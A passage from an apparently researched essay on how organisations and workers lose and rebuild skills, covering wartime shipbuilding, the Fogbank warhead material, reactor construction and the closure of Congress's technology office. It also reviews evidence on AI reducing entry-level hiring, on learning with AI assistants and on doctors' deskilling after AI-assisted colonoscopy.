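During the Second World War, 16 American shipyards delivered 2,699 Liberty ships, a standard type of cargo ship, in four years, according to the working paper *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 1999). In 1990, Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple used this programme to make an early estimate of organisational forgetting, with the formula that Benkard later adopted. Thompson re-examined the original records in the National Archives for *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (2007) and found much lower rates of forgetting,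 which "may well be zero".

The blogger kingcnut, in *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, quotes a summary by the researcher César Hidalgo that gives monthly rates for both studies. Compounding them over twelve months gives the yearly losses:

| Estimate | Loss per month | Loss after a year without production |
|---|---|---|
| Liberty ships, Argote and colleagues | 15–25% | 86–97% |
| Liberty ships, Thompson, in Hidalgo's summary | 3–6% | 31–52% |
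| Liberty ships, Thompson's lowest estimate | About 0% | About 0% |
| L-1011 airliner, Benkard | 4% | 39% |

The estimates differ so much because nobody observes forgetting directly. Researchers infer it when labour hours fail to fall as expected, so anything else that raises the hours can look like forgetting. If a yard switched to a more complicated ship, for example, its workers would seem to have got worse. Thompson's records made it possible to allow for such changes.

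New equipment causes a similar problem. In the published version of the working paper, Thompson (2001) found that estimates of learning changed once they took investment in the yards into account. If a researcher credits experience with an improvement that came from new cranes, the estimated learning rate will be too high, and the researcher will have to assume a lot of forgetting to explain why later ships did not improve as fast. Steady production hides this mistake because, as Benkard notes, the same data might fit a learning rate of 20 percent with no forgetting, or 25 percent with some.

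The yearly loss in these industries was therefore probably between zero and a half, and the highest estimates for the shipyards are hard to believe. But all the figures measure labour hours, and Thompson also found that the yards gained some of their speed by sacrificing quality. A hospital that judged its reviewers by how many changes they handled in a day could likewise overlook a fall in quality.

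### Fogbank

Fogbank is a secret material in the W76, a warhead carried by American submarines. The government made it in the 1980s, stopped in the early 1990s, and dismantled the factory except for a small pilot plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the warheads, began a programme to refurbish the W76 and needed more Fogbank. By then almost all the experienced staff had left, and they had kept few records, according to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office.

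The NNSA saw the danger and planned three safeguards. It would open a new factory by March 2005, which left two years to relearn the process. In the meantime, it would experiment in the pilot plant. It would also develop a substitute that was easier to make, but it soon dropped this plan, partly because it was confident that it could make Fogbank again. In its own review of an earlier warhead, the agency had warned against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again".

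In 2003 the NNSA ran out of money for the pilot plant. Work there resumed in 2004, but less was done than planned. The new factory, the first at its site in 30 years, opened about a year late, which halved the time for relearning. In March 2007 problems emerged with the final batches. An emergency effort called "Code Blue" failed to fix them in time, and the NNSA finished the first refurbished warhead in September 2008, a year late.

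The delay and the repairs cost 69 million dollars. Of this, 22 million went to solving the production problem, 23 million to developing a substitute after all, and 24 million to keeping the warhead assembly plant on standby, which included keeping its technicians in practice.

The NNSA denies that it forgot how to make FOGBANK. It says that any complex new process has such problems, but accepts that retirements made this one harder (*NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK*, reproduced by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2009). The Center itself blames bad management more than lost expertise. Both probably mattered, because better managers would have left more time to relearn the process, and the NNSA would have had much less to relearn with the original team and factory.

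Nobody had ever known one of the facts needed to make Fogbank again. The Los Alamos weapons laboratory's 2009 article, *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*, explained that the old process had depended on an impurity in the raw material, which the new factory removed because it cleaned the material better. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so they could not have written it down or told their successors. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* takes the article as proof that the NNSA only needed to give the problem some emphasis. Production did succeed from spring 2008, about two years after the new factory opened.

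### Nuclear reactors

Western companies had much more expensive problems when they resumed building nuclear reactors. France began work on its Civaux 2 reactor in 1991 and did not start another until Flamanville 3 in 2007. The French utility EDF expected Flamanville 3 to cost 3.3 billion euros and start up in 2012. It first supplied electricity in December 2024, by which time EDF's cost estimate had risen to 13.2 billion euros, before interest.

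The industrialist Jean-Martin Folz reviewed the project for EDF in 2019 and blamed a widespread loss of skills. Welding was a particular weakness, and EDF had to redo welds on the main steam pipes. But he also criticised unrealistic targets, weak project management and a design that was far from complete when work began.

The two new nuclear reactors at Vogtle in Georgia were the first to start construction in the United States in more than thirty years. Work began in 2013. The reactors opened in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and cost more than twice the original estimate of 14 billion dollars.

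It is hard to say how much of this was forgetting, because the designs were also new. China had been building reactors without a break, and its first one of the Flamanville type still took nine years. That is about half as long as Flamanville took, which suggests that staying in practice helps, but Chinese projects differ from French ones in many other ways. *The Costs of the French Nuclear Scale-up* (Grubler, 2010) found that French construction costs rose even while the country was building one reactor after another.

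Finland began building a reactor of the same type in 2005. The following year, its nuclear regulator investigated faulty concrete and steelwork and found that the builder had hired subcontractors with no experience of nuclear work. Finland had kept its older reactors running, so its inspectors had stayed in practice even though its construction industry had not.

### Could people forget how to build the bomb?

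MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that people could partly lose even the most heavily documented technology. The physics would survive in textbooks. But designers also rely on tacit knowledge, which they pass on by working together. If they stopped designing weapons and trained no successors, later builders would have to do something like reinventing them.

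Mackenzie and Spinardi's main evidence is how hard it was to copy the first atomic bomb. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch of the bomb, its measurements and a detailed description. Soviet scientists were excellent and had Stalin's full support, but they took four years to build a copy, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent the bomb. Britain also took longer than the Americans, even though several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb. Mackenzie and Spinardi concede in a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, that part of the Soviet delay came from having to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war.

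The usual reply is that inventing something is harder than repeating it. Christopher Ford, a former American arms control official, argues in *Critiquing the “Irreversibility” of Nuclear Disarmament*, on the New Paradigms Forum, that rebuilding nuclear weapons would be "vastly easier that second time because everyone now knows this is possible". People who know a problem can be solved don't give up after the first failures, and they waste less effort on dead ends.

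An American experiment in the 1960s supports Ford. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how a weapons laboratory asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from public information. They produced a credible design on paper within about three years, but they did not have to make plutonium or machine any parts.

MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that knowing a bomb can be built would help, and that someone willing to take short cuts might make a crude one fairly quickly. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a crude bomb is much easier to make than a reliable copy of a modern one. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back* reports that some experts consulted for an earlier study by Ford doubted that people who had never worked on the existing American designs could rebuild them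 quickly and reliably. Similarly, a new team might soon write a usable dosing program for the hospital but struggle to maintain the old one safely.

Part of the argument could be checked after the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992. The anthropologist Laura McNamara spent six years at Los Alamos. In *TRUTH is Generated HERE* (2006), she describes staff who joked about being dinosaurs and an engineer who worried that younger colleagues might not be able to carry out a test if the government asked for one. But she found the weapons programmes "remarkably healthy", with several thousand specialists and billions of dollars a year for computer models and experiments.

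This shows that an organisation can survive for years without its central activity if someone pays for enough related work, but it is weaker evidence that the skills survived. McNamara observed that nobody was openly challenging the weapons' credibility, but without tests it is hard to know whether that confidence was justified.

### When the overseers go

Oversight can also lapse while the job still exists. Air Force officials told GAO that the officer assigned to check the NNSA's refurbishment of another weapon, the B61 bomb, lacked the technical and managerial expertise to do it. The Air Force did not object that tests were missing until the NNSA was about to start full production, and the NNSA scheduled the extra tests to finish after the bombs had gone back into service.

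Congress went further and closed an entire oversight body, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). It had created the office in 1972 to study new technologies and set out the options for legislators. The OTA had about 200 staff, a board of six Democrats and six Republicans, and a budget of a little over 20 million dollars a year. It published some 750 reports. One, in 1983, reviewed the evidence on lie detectors and found little support for using them to screen employees. Five years later Congress banned most private employers from doing so.

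A new Republican majority ended funding for the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1995 as part of cuts to Congress's own budget. Legislators then relied on the Congressional Research Service, the National Academies and outside groups. The Government Accountability Office tried its first technology assessment in 2002 and set up a larger science and technology team in 2019. That year the House voted for $6 million to revive the OTA, but the final budget did not include the money.

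Critics said the OTA was slow, duplicated other bodies' work and leaned to the left, citing its sceptical reports on missile defence. Its defenders say its board kept it balanced, and that no successor has had both its depth and its close contact with congressional committees. In a 2019 review for Congress, the National Academy of Public Administration recommended strengthening existing bodies instead of reviving the OTA. Nobody has shown that Congress passed worse laws on technology after 1995, and this would be hard to show because so much else about Congress changed too.

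The reports of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) are still online, but Congress can't use them to assess a new AI system. It would need staff like the OTA's, who knew which experts to ask and how to write something that both parties would read. Parliaments in Britain and Germany set up similar offices around 1990 and have kept them, so Congress could still learn from their staff.

### How long rebuilding took

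| Capability | Time without practice | Time to restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft production after a strike | Length of the strike | Costs soon back to normal |
| Fogbank | About ten years | Eight years, two of them in the new factory |
| Reactor building in France | 16 years between starts | 17 years for the first reactor |
| Reactor building in the United States | More than 30 years | 10 to 11 years for the first two reactors |
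| Technology assessment inside Congress | Seven years until the first trial | A larger team after another 17 years |

The length of a gap in practice does not predict how long an organisation takes to rebuild a skill. America paused reactor construction for longer than France did, but finished sooner. How many experienced staff remain seems to matter more. Aircraft makers recovered quickly from strikes because nearly everyone came back, and the weapons laboratories kept working without tests because thousands of specialists stayed. Where most of the veterans had left, rebuilding took years. These are only a handful of cases, and the organisations with the longest gaps also lost the most veterans, so the two effects are hard to separate.

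Having veterans is not always enough either. Britain had a few veterans of the American bomb project and was still slow to build its own bomb, probably because each knew only part of the work. The Fogbank veterans could not have explained the impurity. The engineers who solved that problem had a surviving pilot plant and, eventually, plenty of money and attention.

They could also tell that they had failed, because the batches were unusable. If a hospital rebuilt its review team after ten years and the new reviewers missed a dangerous change, nobody would know until a child received the wrong dose, unless the hospital had tested them on errors it had planted.

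## What if young people never get the work that trains experts?

A new programmer at the hospital starts with jobs that hardly matter, such as correcting a label or changing how a screen displays the date. A senior reviewer checks each change, sends some back and explains why. After a year or two, the programmer gets small changes to the dosing rules and sees a few of them go wrong. After about ten years, the same person can sense that something is wrong with a stranger's change before working out what it is. The hospital assigns the early jobs because it needs them done, and the training is a by-product.

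AI can now correct the labels, so the hospital may stop hiring juniors. Suppose it has 40 reviewers, one of each age from 25 to 64, and each needs ten years to become an expert. Every year one retires and a 25-year-old joins, until the hospital stops hiring:

| Years since hiring stopped | Juniors | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 30 |
| 5 | 5 | 30 |
| 10 | 0 | 30 |
| 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 30 | 0 | 10 |
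| 40 | 0 | 0 |

For the first ten years the hospital has as many experts as ever, because the last juniors qualify as fast as the oldest experts retire. If it went back to hiring one junior a year in year 20, the first of them would become an expert in year 30, and the team would not have 30 experts again until year 60. It could hire faster, but only as many juniors as the remaining experts had time to teach.

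Real teams are less orderly, and a hospital that runs short of experts can usually recruit one from elsewhere, but only while other employers are still training people.

### Hiring in the jobs AI can do

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the best-known evidence that employers are cutting back on beginners. It uses US payroll records from ADP that cover between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month, up to June 2026. It ranks occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could take over or speed up, and divides them into five groups.

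Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. For every 100 young people in exposed jobs at the start, there were 89 at the end, and there would have been 110 if they had kept pace:

shortfall = 1 − 89 / 110 = 19 percent

On data up to July 2025, the same calculation gave 15 percent.

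Young workers lost ground mostly because employers hired fewer people. Those already in jobs exposed to AI became less likely to leave or lose them. Older workers in the same occupations did well, and the number aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10 percent. The losses among the young were concentrated in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks to AI, judging by a sample of conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Experienced workers gained most in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge. This is roughly what one would expect if AI were taking over the tasks juniors start with, but not the work that requires a senior's judgement.

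But Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI is the cause. Exposed occupations differ from others in many ways, and the gap changes when the comparison allows for them. These figures compare the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, for workers aged 22 to 25:

| What the comparison allows for | Gap in employment growth, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 percentage points |
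| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
| Remote work | 15 points |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | 9 points |
| All three | 8 points |

The last two gaps could be zero by the usual statistical standard. The effects of education and AI are hard to separate because graduates do most of the exposed work. In the least exposed fifth of occupations, none has more than 35 percent graduates. If AI replaces people because it has learned what universities teach, adjusting for education removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure. If graduate hiring fell for some other reason, the smaller, adjusted figure is the better estimate.

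The pandemic is another complication, because exposed occupations did unusually well in 2020 and some of what followed was the end of that boom. But the boom was over by November 2022, and the gap kept widening for more than three years afterwards.

A bigger worry is that the payroll data may not represent the country. Over 2022 to 2024, they show exposed young workers falling behind by 13 points, while the government's American Community Survey shows a gap of about 2 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources roughly agree about professional, information and financial firms, with gaps of 23 and 21 points. They disagree about education, health and public administration, where the payrolls show exposed young workers falling behind by 7 points and the survey shows them ahead by 25. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey explain some of this disagreement. The evidence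 is therefore weakest for the part of the economy that includes hospitals.

### Longer searches, but no jump in graduate unemployment

If young people are missing from payrolls, some of them should appear among the unemployed. In *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, an analysis for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, Kaymak (2026) found that unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, especially among the young. Workers in these occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, but were not losing their jobs any faster.

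The Dallas Fed also found that layoffs were not the main cause of lower employment among young people in exposed jobs, but it gave less weight than the Cleveland Fed did to slow job searches by the unemployed. The main change was that fewer people moved straight into these jobs from outside the workforce, as students do when they have a job waiting at graduation. The two banks are explaining slightly different things, because the Cleveland analysis covers unemployed people, and a student who never starts looking for work doesn't count as unemployed.

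In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked for the effect among recent graduates, where it should be easiest to see. They used the government's monthly household survey for June, July and August 2026 to study people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year, so they compared 2026 with earlier summers. They also compared the group with older graduates and with young people without degrees. Unemployment among the recent graduates did not jump, and it did not rise significantly relative to either comparison group. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this wider measure did not increase significantly in 2026 either.

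This is good evidence against a collapse in the graduate job market. It is weaker evidence that young people are still getting the work that trains experts, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but took a job in a garden centre counts as employed. Many young people appear to have made a similar switch. In the payroll data, growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the losses in exposed ones, so total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only about 2 percent. That is tolerable for the labour market, but each such switch leaves one fewer person learning to review software.

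The weak job market for young workers may have causes other than AI. Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026) points out that this market began to weaken before ChatGPT was widely available, as the Federal Reserve raised interest rates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the most interest-sensitive jobs, such as construction, are among the least exposed to AI, and that the gap kept growing after rates peaked. Their measure of interest sensitivity predates 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss the effect of higher rates on office jobs. Other researchers blame remote work, which makes it harder to train beginners.

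AI is also only part of a wider slowdown. In *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates* (2026), Borovičková and Macaluso found that unemployed people's chances of finding work fell most in occupations exposed to AI. But in a follow-up, *Aggregate or Structural?* (2026), they calculated that workers in less exposed occupations account for about half of the overall decline since mid-2023. According to CIO Dive, the economists Rodgers and Kassens attribute about a third of the rise in unemployment at ages 18 to 24 to growing demand for AI-related skills. If they are right, some young people are losing out because employers want beginners who already know how to use AI, rather than because employers don't want beginners.

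Job advertisements suggest a modest change in entry-level hiring so far. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found that the entry-level share of advertisements had fallen in industries that use AI heavily. In the year to June 2026 it was 3 to 8 percent below its average since 2021, while across the whole economy it had hardly changed. The report also found that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000, or roughly 2 percent, since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.

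The United States is therefore a long way from broad displacement. Total employment at the firms in the ADP data grew by about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 percent even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. The sample excludes firms that closed, so employment in the whole economy grew more slowly, but the steady rate of long-term unemployment reported by the Minneapolis Fed supports the same conclusion. First jobs have probably become scarcer in some office occupations, by an uncertain amount and only partly because of AI. That would be a small problem for employment and a larger one for the supply of experts in the 2040s.

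### Can people catch up later?

Evidence from earlier slumps suggests that people who start work late may not learn at 30 what they would have learned at 23. *The Effect of Labor Market Conditions at Entry on Workers' Long-Term Skills* (Arellano-Bover, 2020) used tests of work-related cognitive skills taken by adults in 19 countries. People who had faced higher unemployment between the ages of 18 and 25 had lower skills at ages 36 to 59. High unemployment between 26 and 35 had no such effect.

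People stayed in education longer when jobs were scarce, but they still ended up with lower skills. The extra schooling apparently did not replace what they would have learned at work. Most of the loss was among people whose parents had little education, perhaps because better-off families can find other ways to help their children start a career.

Most young people find some job even in a bad year, so the quality of first jobs may matter as much as their number. Arellano-Bover also followed young Germans and found that those at large firms gained skill faster than those at small ones. In bad times, more young people start at small firms. A small firm may have nobody with time to teach them, or may offer fewer kinds of work to learn from.

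These results come from tests of general skill, which would not show whether someone could review dosing software. They also come from slumps that hit most employers at once, whereas AI may eliminate some entry-level jobs and create others. Still, the early twenties seem to be an unusually bad time to be out of work, because the results agree with the evidence from the Greek teachers, who were mostly beginners, and from the Germans who lost interest in politics after early unemployment.

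### Learning with an assistant that knows the answer

Young people who do get a first job will mostly learn it with AI at hand. To test how this affects learning, Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 software engineers to write two short programs with Trio, a package of ready-made code that none of them had used. Half had a chat assistant that could see their work and write the whole solution if asked. All 52 then took a quiz, without AI, on the ideas they had just used.

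The engineers who used AI scored 50 percent on average, and those who didn't scored 67 percent. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. According to Anthropic, where Shen and Tamkin did the research, the gap in scores was largest on questions about finding and explaining errors, the skill reviewers most need. The engineers without AI made more mistakes along the way and had to fix them, and Shen and Tamkin suspect that this is how they learned.

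Scores varied widely with how people used the assistant. Four engineers who handed over the entire task were the fastest, at 19.5 minutes, and scored 39 percent. Seven others, who asked the assistant only about concepts and wrote the code themselves, took 22 minutes and scored 65 percent, about the same as the group without AI. These groups are very small, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may already have been keener learners.

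The quiz came right after the task, so it didn't measure what anyone remembered a month later. Anthropic describes the engineers as mostly junior, but more than half had at least seven years of coding experience. The experiment is therefore better evidence about experienced people learning an unfamiliar tool than about beginners learning a trade. Beginners might do worse, since they know less about what to ask.

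*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes a much larger trial, published by Bastani and colleagues in 2025, of nearly 1,000 high-school pupils learning mathematics. One group practised with a chatbot based on GPT-4 that would answer anything. They did 48 percent better on the practice problems than pupils who had no AI, but 17 percent worse on an exam taken without the chatbot. A second group used the same model with instructions to give hints instead of solutions. They did 127 percent better in practice, and their exam results were not detectably worse than those of pupils who had no AI. A teacher who looked only at the practice scores would have concluded that both chatbots were a success.

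Other trials point in both directions:

| Trial, as Fan reports it | Participants | Later result without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 1,222 | Worse by about 0.4 standard deviations, mainly among people who had asked for solutions |
| Barcaui | 120 | 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later |
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 | Better by 0.27 standard deviations, with most of the gain still there a week later |

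In the trial where AI helped, the people who gained most had asked it for explanations. Those who had used it to write text lost their advantage when they could no longer use it. In another trial, people practised responding to others with empathy while AI criticised their attempts, and they improved by almost one standard deviation.

People who rely on AI may also have been weaker to start with, so studies without random assignment are hard to interpret. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked. Some of that difference could have existed before anyone asked for help. The study also found that people's scores with AI poorly predicted their scores without it.

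Fan thinks people learn when they do the thinking themselves and AI comments on it, and learn little when AI does the thinking. This fits nearly all of these results. But researchers can only control which tools people get, not whether they think, and people can copy down a hint without understanding it. Fan also warns against applying the results to whole populations. AI companies can see millions of conversations but not whether users can do the task alone, and the experiments that test this have at most about a thousand participants.

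### Customer service staff who kept what they learned

The most encouraging evidence comes from *Generative AI at Work* (2025). Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer service agents as their employer introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies during online chats. With it, agents resolved 15 percent more problems an hour on average, and the newest and least skilled agents gained the most.

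When the software occasionally broke down, agents who had been using it still dealt with customers faster than they had before they got it. They seem to have learned something from its suggestions rather than just passing them on.

Unlike the engineers who handed over their coding task, these agents had to read each suggestion and decide whether to send it, and the customer's reply soon showed whether it had worked. The assistant had also learned from the company's best agents, so a beginner was in effect seeing what a skilled colleague would say, dozens of times a day. When an AI system writes and tests a dosing change from start to finish, a junior has much less to copy and gets no reply from a customer.

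Speed in customer service is also very different from the ability to catch errors. A new agent could learn good phrases from the assistant and still be unable to tell when it was wrong about a refund. The outages tested whether agents could manage without the assistant, but not whether they could check its answers.

### Why an employer might not train anyone

Hospitals might stop training juniors once AI can do the juniors' work, even though every hospital will need expert reviewers in 20 years. One reason, long known to economists, is that an employer who pays to train a worker can then lose that worker to a competitor.

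Suppose a junior reviewer costs the hospital 45,000 dollars a year in pay and 25,000 in senior staff's time, and does simple fixes worth 75,000. The hospital gains 5,000 a year, and the training is a free by-product. Then an AI system offers to do the same fixes for 10,000. The junior's work is now worth no more than that, and employing the junior loses 60,000 a year:

10,000 − 45,000 − 25,000 = −60,000

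After three years, the hospital has spent 180,000 dollars training someone who may soon be very valuable. But other hospitals can offer that person a salary that reflects their value, so the first hospital has to pay the full market rate to keep them and never recovers what it spent. A hospital does better by training nobody and recruiting from its neighbours, but that advantage disappears once they all do the same.

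The junior gains more from the training than the hospital does and could, in principle, pay for it by accepting lower wages. Junior bankers and doctors already do something like this when they work very long hours for their pay. But in this example, the hospital would still lose 15,000 a year if the junior worked for nothing. So the junior would have to pay the hospital, and a bank won't readily lend money for that, since it can't check what the junior is learning or repossess the skills if the junior defaults.

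*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models this problem across a whole economy. Everyone works first as a novice and then as an expert. Each novice does routine tasks for one expert, picks up that expert's tacit knowledge, and becomes exactly as skilled. Only the best experts can profitably run a team, so only their knowledge is passed on, and each generation is more skilled than the last.

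If every expert needs four novices, and there are as many novices as experts, only the best quarter of experts have a team. Now suppose machines take over some of the routine work, so each expert needs only three. The best quarter then employ three quarters of the novices, and the other quarter work for experts who previously weren't good enough to have a team. Output rises straight away, because machines do the routine tasks better and more experts are producing, but a quarter of the next generation learns from worse teachers.

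In the long run, the model implies a simple formula for how much skill grows:

skill of the next generation / skill of this one = (novices per expert)^(1/α)

Here α describes how unequal experts are in skill, with a smaller α meaning that a few are far better than the rest. With an illustrative α of 3, skill grows by 59 percent a generation if each expert has four novices and by 44 percent if each has three. Over a 30-year generation, that is about 1.6 percent a year with four novices and 1.2 percent with three. Compared with an economy without the machines, the economy is richer at first but may be poorer later.

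Every novice in this model stays employed, so the damage would not show up in counts of young people in work, such as those by Fairlie and Wu and the Federal Reserve banks. Researchers would have to track where beginners work and whom they learn from. Ide has only anecdotes about this, such as reports of graduates joining mid-sized firms that used to struggle to attract them, but Arellano-Bover's finding about large and small firms suggests that where beginners work could matter.

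### When the model predicts no harm

In Ide's model, automation does no lasting damage if it lets the best experts train more beginners in total. Suppose AI halves the time a senior reviewer spends supervising each project, so the reviewer can run two at once. If each project now needs three juniors instead of four, the reviewer trains six people instead of four, and skill grows faster than before. Ide doubts that this is happening yet, because the evidence on hiring looks more like AI displacing beginners, and because an expert's attention may limit how many people they can train.

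New kinds of work can have the same effect. If a technology creates tasks that only people can do, the best experts hire more novices to do them, and those novices learn from the experts. The problem would also be much smaller if novices could borrow to pay for training with a good teacher. Governments could offer such loans, as they do for students, though trainees might hesitate to borrow for a career that AI could take over before they repay the loan.

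The model is theoretical, and nobody has tested its predictions about AI. It assumes that beginners learn mainly by working beside an expert. Ide cites some support for this from a study of a large company, where younger engineers received more feedback and later wrote better code when they sat near experienced colleagues. But the basic model does not include AI as a teacher, and the results for the pupils with the guided tutor and for the customer service agents suggest that AI can teach fairly well. The model also assumes that machines never learn to do the expert's part of the work. If they did, the economy might manage well with fewer human experts, and a shortage would matter mainly because people still wanted to check the machines.

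That checking may be the new work that Ide's more hopeful case requires. AI systems produce far more code than people ever did, and if skilled checking becomes the scarce resource, hospitals could have good reason to hire juniors for it. It is less clear whether juniors could learn the skill just by reviewing code. Today's reviewers learned by writing code that failed and finding out why, and the engineers who skipped that step in Shen and Tamkin's experiment were weakest at finding errors. Hospitals that hire juniors to approve AI's changes may therefore need to have them write some changes too, even though the AI system would be faster.

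## Do people who work with AI keep the skill to check it?

If a government banned hospitals from laying anyone off because of AI, the dosing program's reviewer would keep the job and the authority to stop a change. But an AI system would write the changes, another tool would flag most of the errors, and the reviewer might go months without having to find an error alone. If people lose their skill under these conditions, protecting their jobs would not be enough to keep them able to oversee AI.

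### Colonoscopy in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark anything suspicious in the video. The standard measure of a doctor's performance is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years' experience. As part of a trial, the tool switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the researchers could compare examinations from the three months before it arrived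 with those from AI-free days in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the tool arrived, when the doctors were still getting used to it.

The doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of 795 unaided examinations before the tool arrived and in 22.4 percent of 648 unaided ones afterwards. That is a fall of 6 percentage points, though given the margin of error it could be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

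A before-and-after comparison can't show that the tool caused the fall, because other things changed too. The later group included more men, who have more adenomas. It was also slightly younger, and younger people have fewer. The fall remained after adjusting for age and sex. But the reason for the examination was not recorded in 37 percent of cases, so the two groups may have differed in ways that nobody could adjust for.

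The workload also changed after Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022 and the centres used the free capacity to see people from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have worked faster, though they were not necessarily busier overall because they had stopped screening. The study has no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel. People who had been waiting may also have been less likely to have adenomas.

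Some of the fall may be a return to normal after a few unusually good months. The rate fell by 12.1 percentage points at the centre where it started highest, at 39.7 percent, and by much less at the two centres where it started lowest.

With the tool on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, also below their rate of 28.4 percent before the tool was introduced. They may have become worse even with help, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas.

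The number of advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per examination. This is only mildly reassuring, because advanced adenomas are so rare that the study could have missed a rise or fall of almost half.

### Had the doctors forgotten anything?

Even if the tool caused the whole fall, lack of practice probably doesn't explain it. The doctors did 648 unaided diagnostic examinations in the later period, not many fewer than before. People are unlikely to forget in three months something they have done for decades and still do several times a week.

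Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had become less motivated and less focused when the tool was off. They cite an eye-tracking experiment which found that people's eyes moved around less during a colonoscopy when AI was helping. Doctors who get used to waiting for the tool to mark something may search less thoroughly without it.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more favourable reading in a letter to the journal. They argue that when a tool reliably spots polyps, doctors may sensibly pay more attention to other things, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals don't preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is absent or wrong. In a reply, Budzyń and two co-authors called their own study "hypothesis-generating" and asked for trials to test whether the effect is real.

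### Norway and Japan found no decline

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Mori was also an author of the Polish study. The Norwegian team counted examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

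| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors did better while they had the tool, but after it was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting level. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error still allows a fall from 28 to about 23 percent, so a milder version of the Polish result remains possible. The less experienced doctors were still learning throughout the study, which could have hidden some loss, and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The count also ignored polyps under 5 millimetres, so it would miss any decline in spotting those.

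Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. The decline might therefore disappear once people know they won't have AI to help them, which would fit a lapse of attention better than a loss of skill.

But evidence from Japan does not fit this explanation well. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) studied a hospital that put AI in half of its examination rooms for three years, so its doctors also alternated between working with and without it. Their unaided detection did not decline. Doctors who were good at finding adenomas before the AI arrived kept getting better at finding them unaided, while weaker ones stayed about the same.

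The doctors could have improved over the three years for other reasons. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, notes that the study covered only one centre and that its authors included developers of the AI system. The patients in rooms with AI may also have differed from those in rooms without it. Doctors found invasive cancers in 1.8 percent of examinations without AI and 0.7 percent of those with it. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura attributes this gap mainly to unmeasured differences between the patients, because the tool is unlikely to make doctors miss tumours that averaged two centimetres across.

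Based on the three studies, experienced doctors seem unlikely to suffer a large, lasting loss of skill, at least over a few years in which they still do some of the work without AI. The studies don't rule out a smaller or temporary drop.

### Pilots with the automation switched off

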